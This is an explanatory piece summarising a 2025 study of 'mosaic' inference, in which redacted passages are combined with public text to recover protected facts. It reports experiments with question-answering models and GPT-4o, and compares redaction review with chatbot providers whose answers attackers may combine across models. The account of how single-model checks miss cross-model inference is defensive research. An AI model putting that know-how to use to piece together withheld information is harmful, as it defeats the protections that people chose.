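*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives an example from a 1987 message to Colin Powell. The US government released it twice, with different passages blacked out. One version mentions a discussion of Egypt's debts. The other hides the mention of Egypt but shows a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A newspaper had already reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, the two versions and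 the newspaper report suggest that American officials were considering how debt relief might win permission for more such ships.

Rollings and Oard measured how well redaction prevents such inferences, using 4,000 questions that normally require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, they treated nine paragraphs as already public and a tenth as under review, then removed one sentence at a time from the tenth. Before any removals, the strongest model, built for this kind of question, answered 2,722 correctly. Removing a single sentence prevented the right answer in 639 of these cases. In the other 2,083, no single removal was enough, for example because the public paragraphs already contained what the model needed. Removing several sentences might have prevented more correct answers.

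Finding the right sentence to remove was also difficult. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did no better than chance when Rollings and Oard asked it to suggest one. They also found removals that stopped GPT-4o from answering and tried them on the strongest model. These worked in 285 of 639 possible cases. A reviewer who tests a document against one model can therefore miss what another would infer. An AI provider has the same difficulty, because it doesn't know which other models an attacker will use to combine its answers.

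Like the provider, the reviewer can't see who will combine the pieces and can't take back what has already been released. But the reviewer knows which secrets to protect, works through a finite set of documents and can take time over each. The usual precaution is to withhold a document until someone has reviewed it, and Rollings and Oard note that the cost of review leaves much harmless material unreleased. A chatbot provider can't take the same precaution, because the chatbot's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them.
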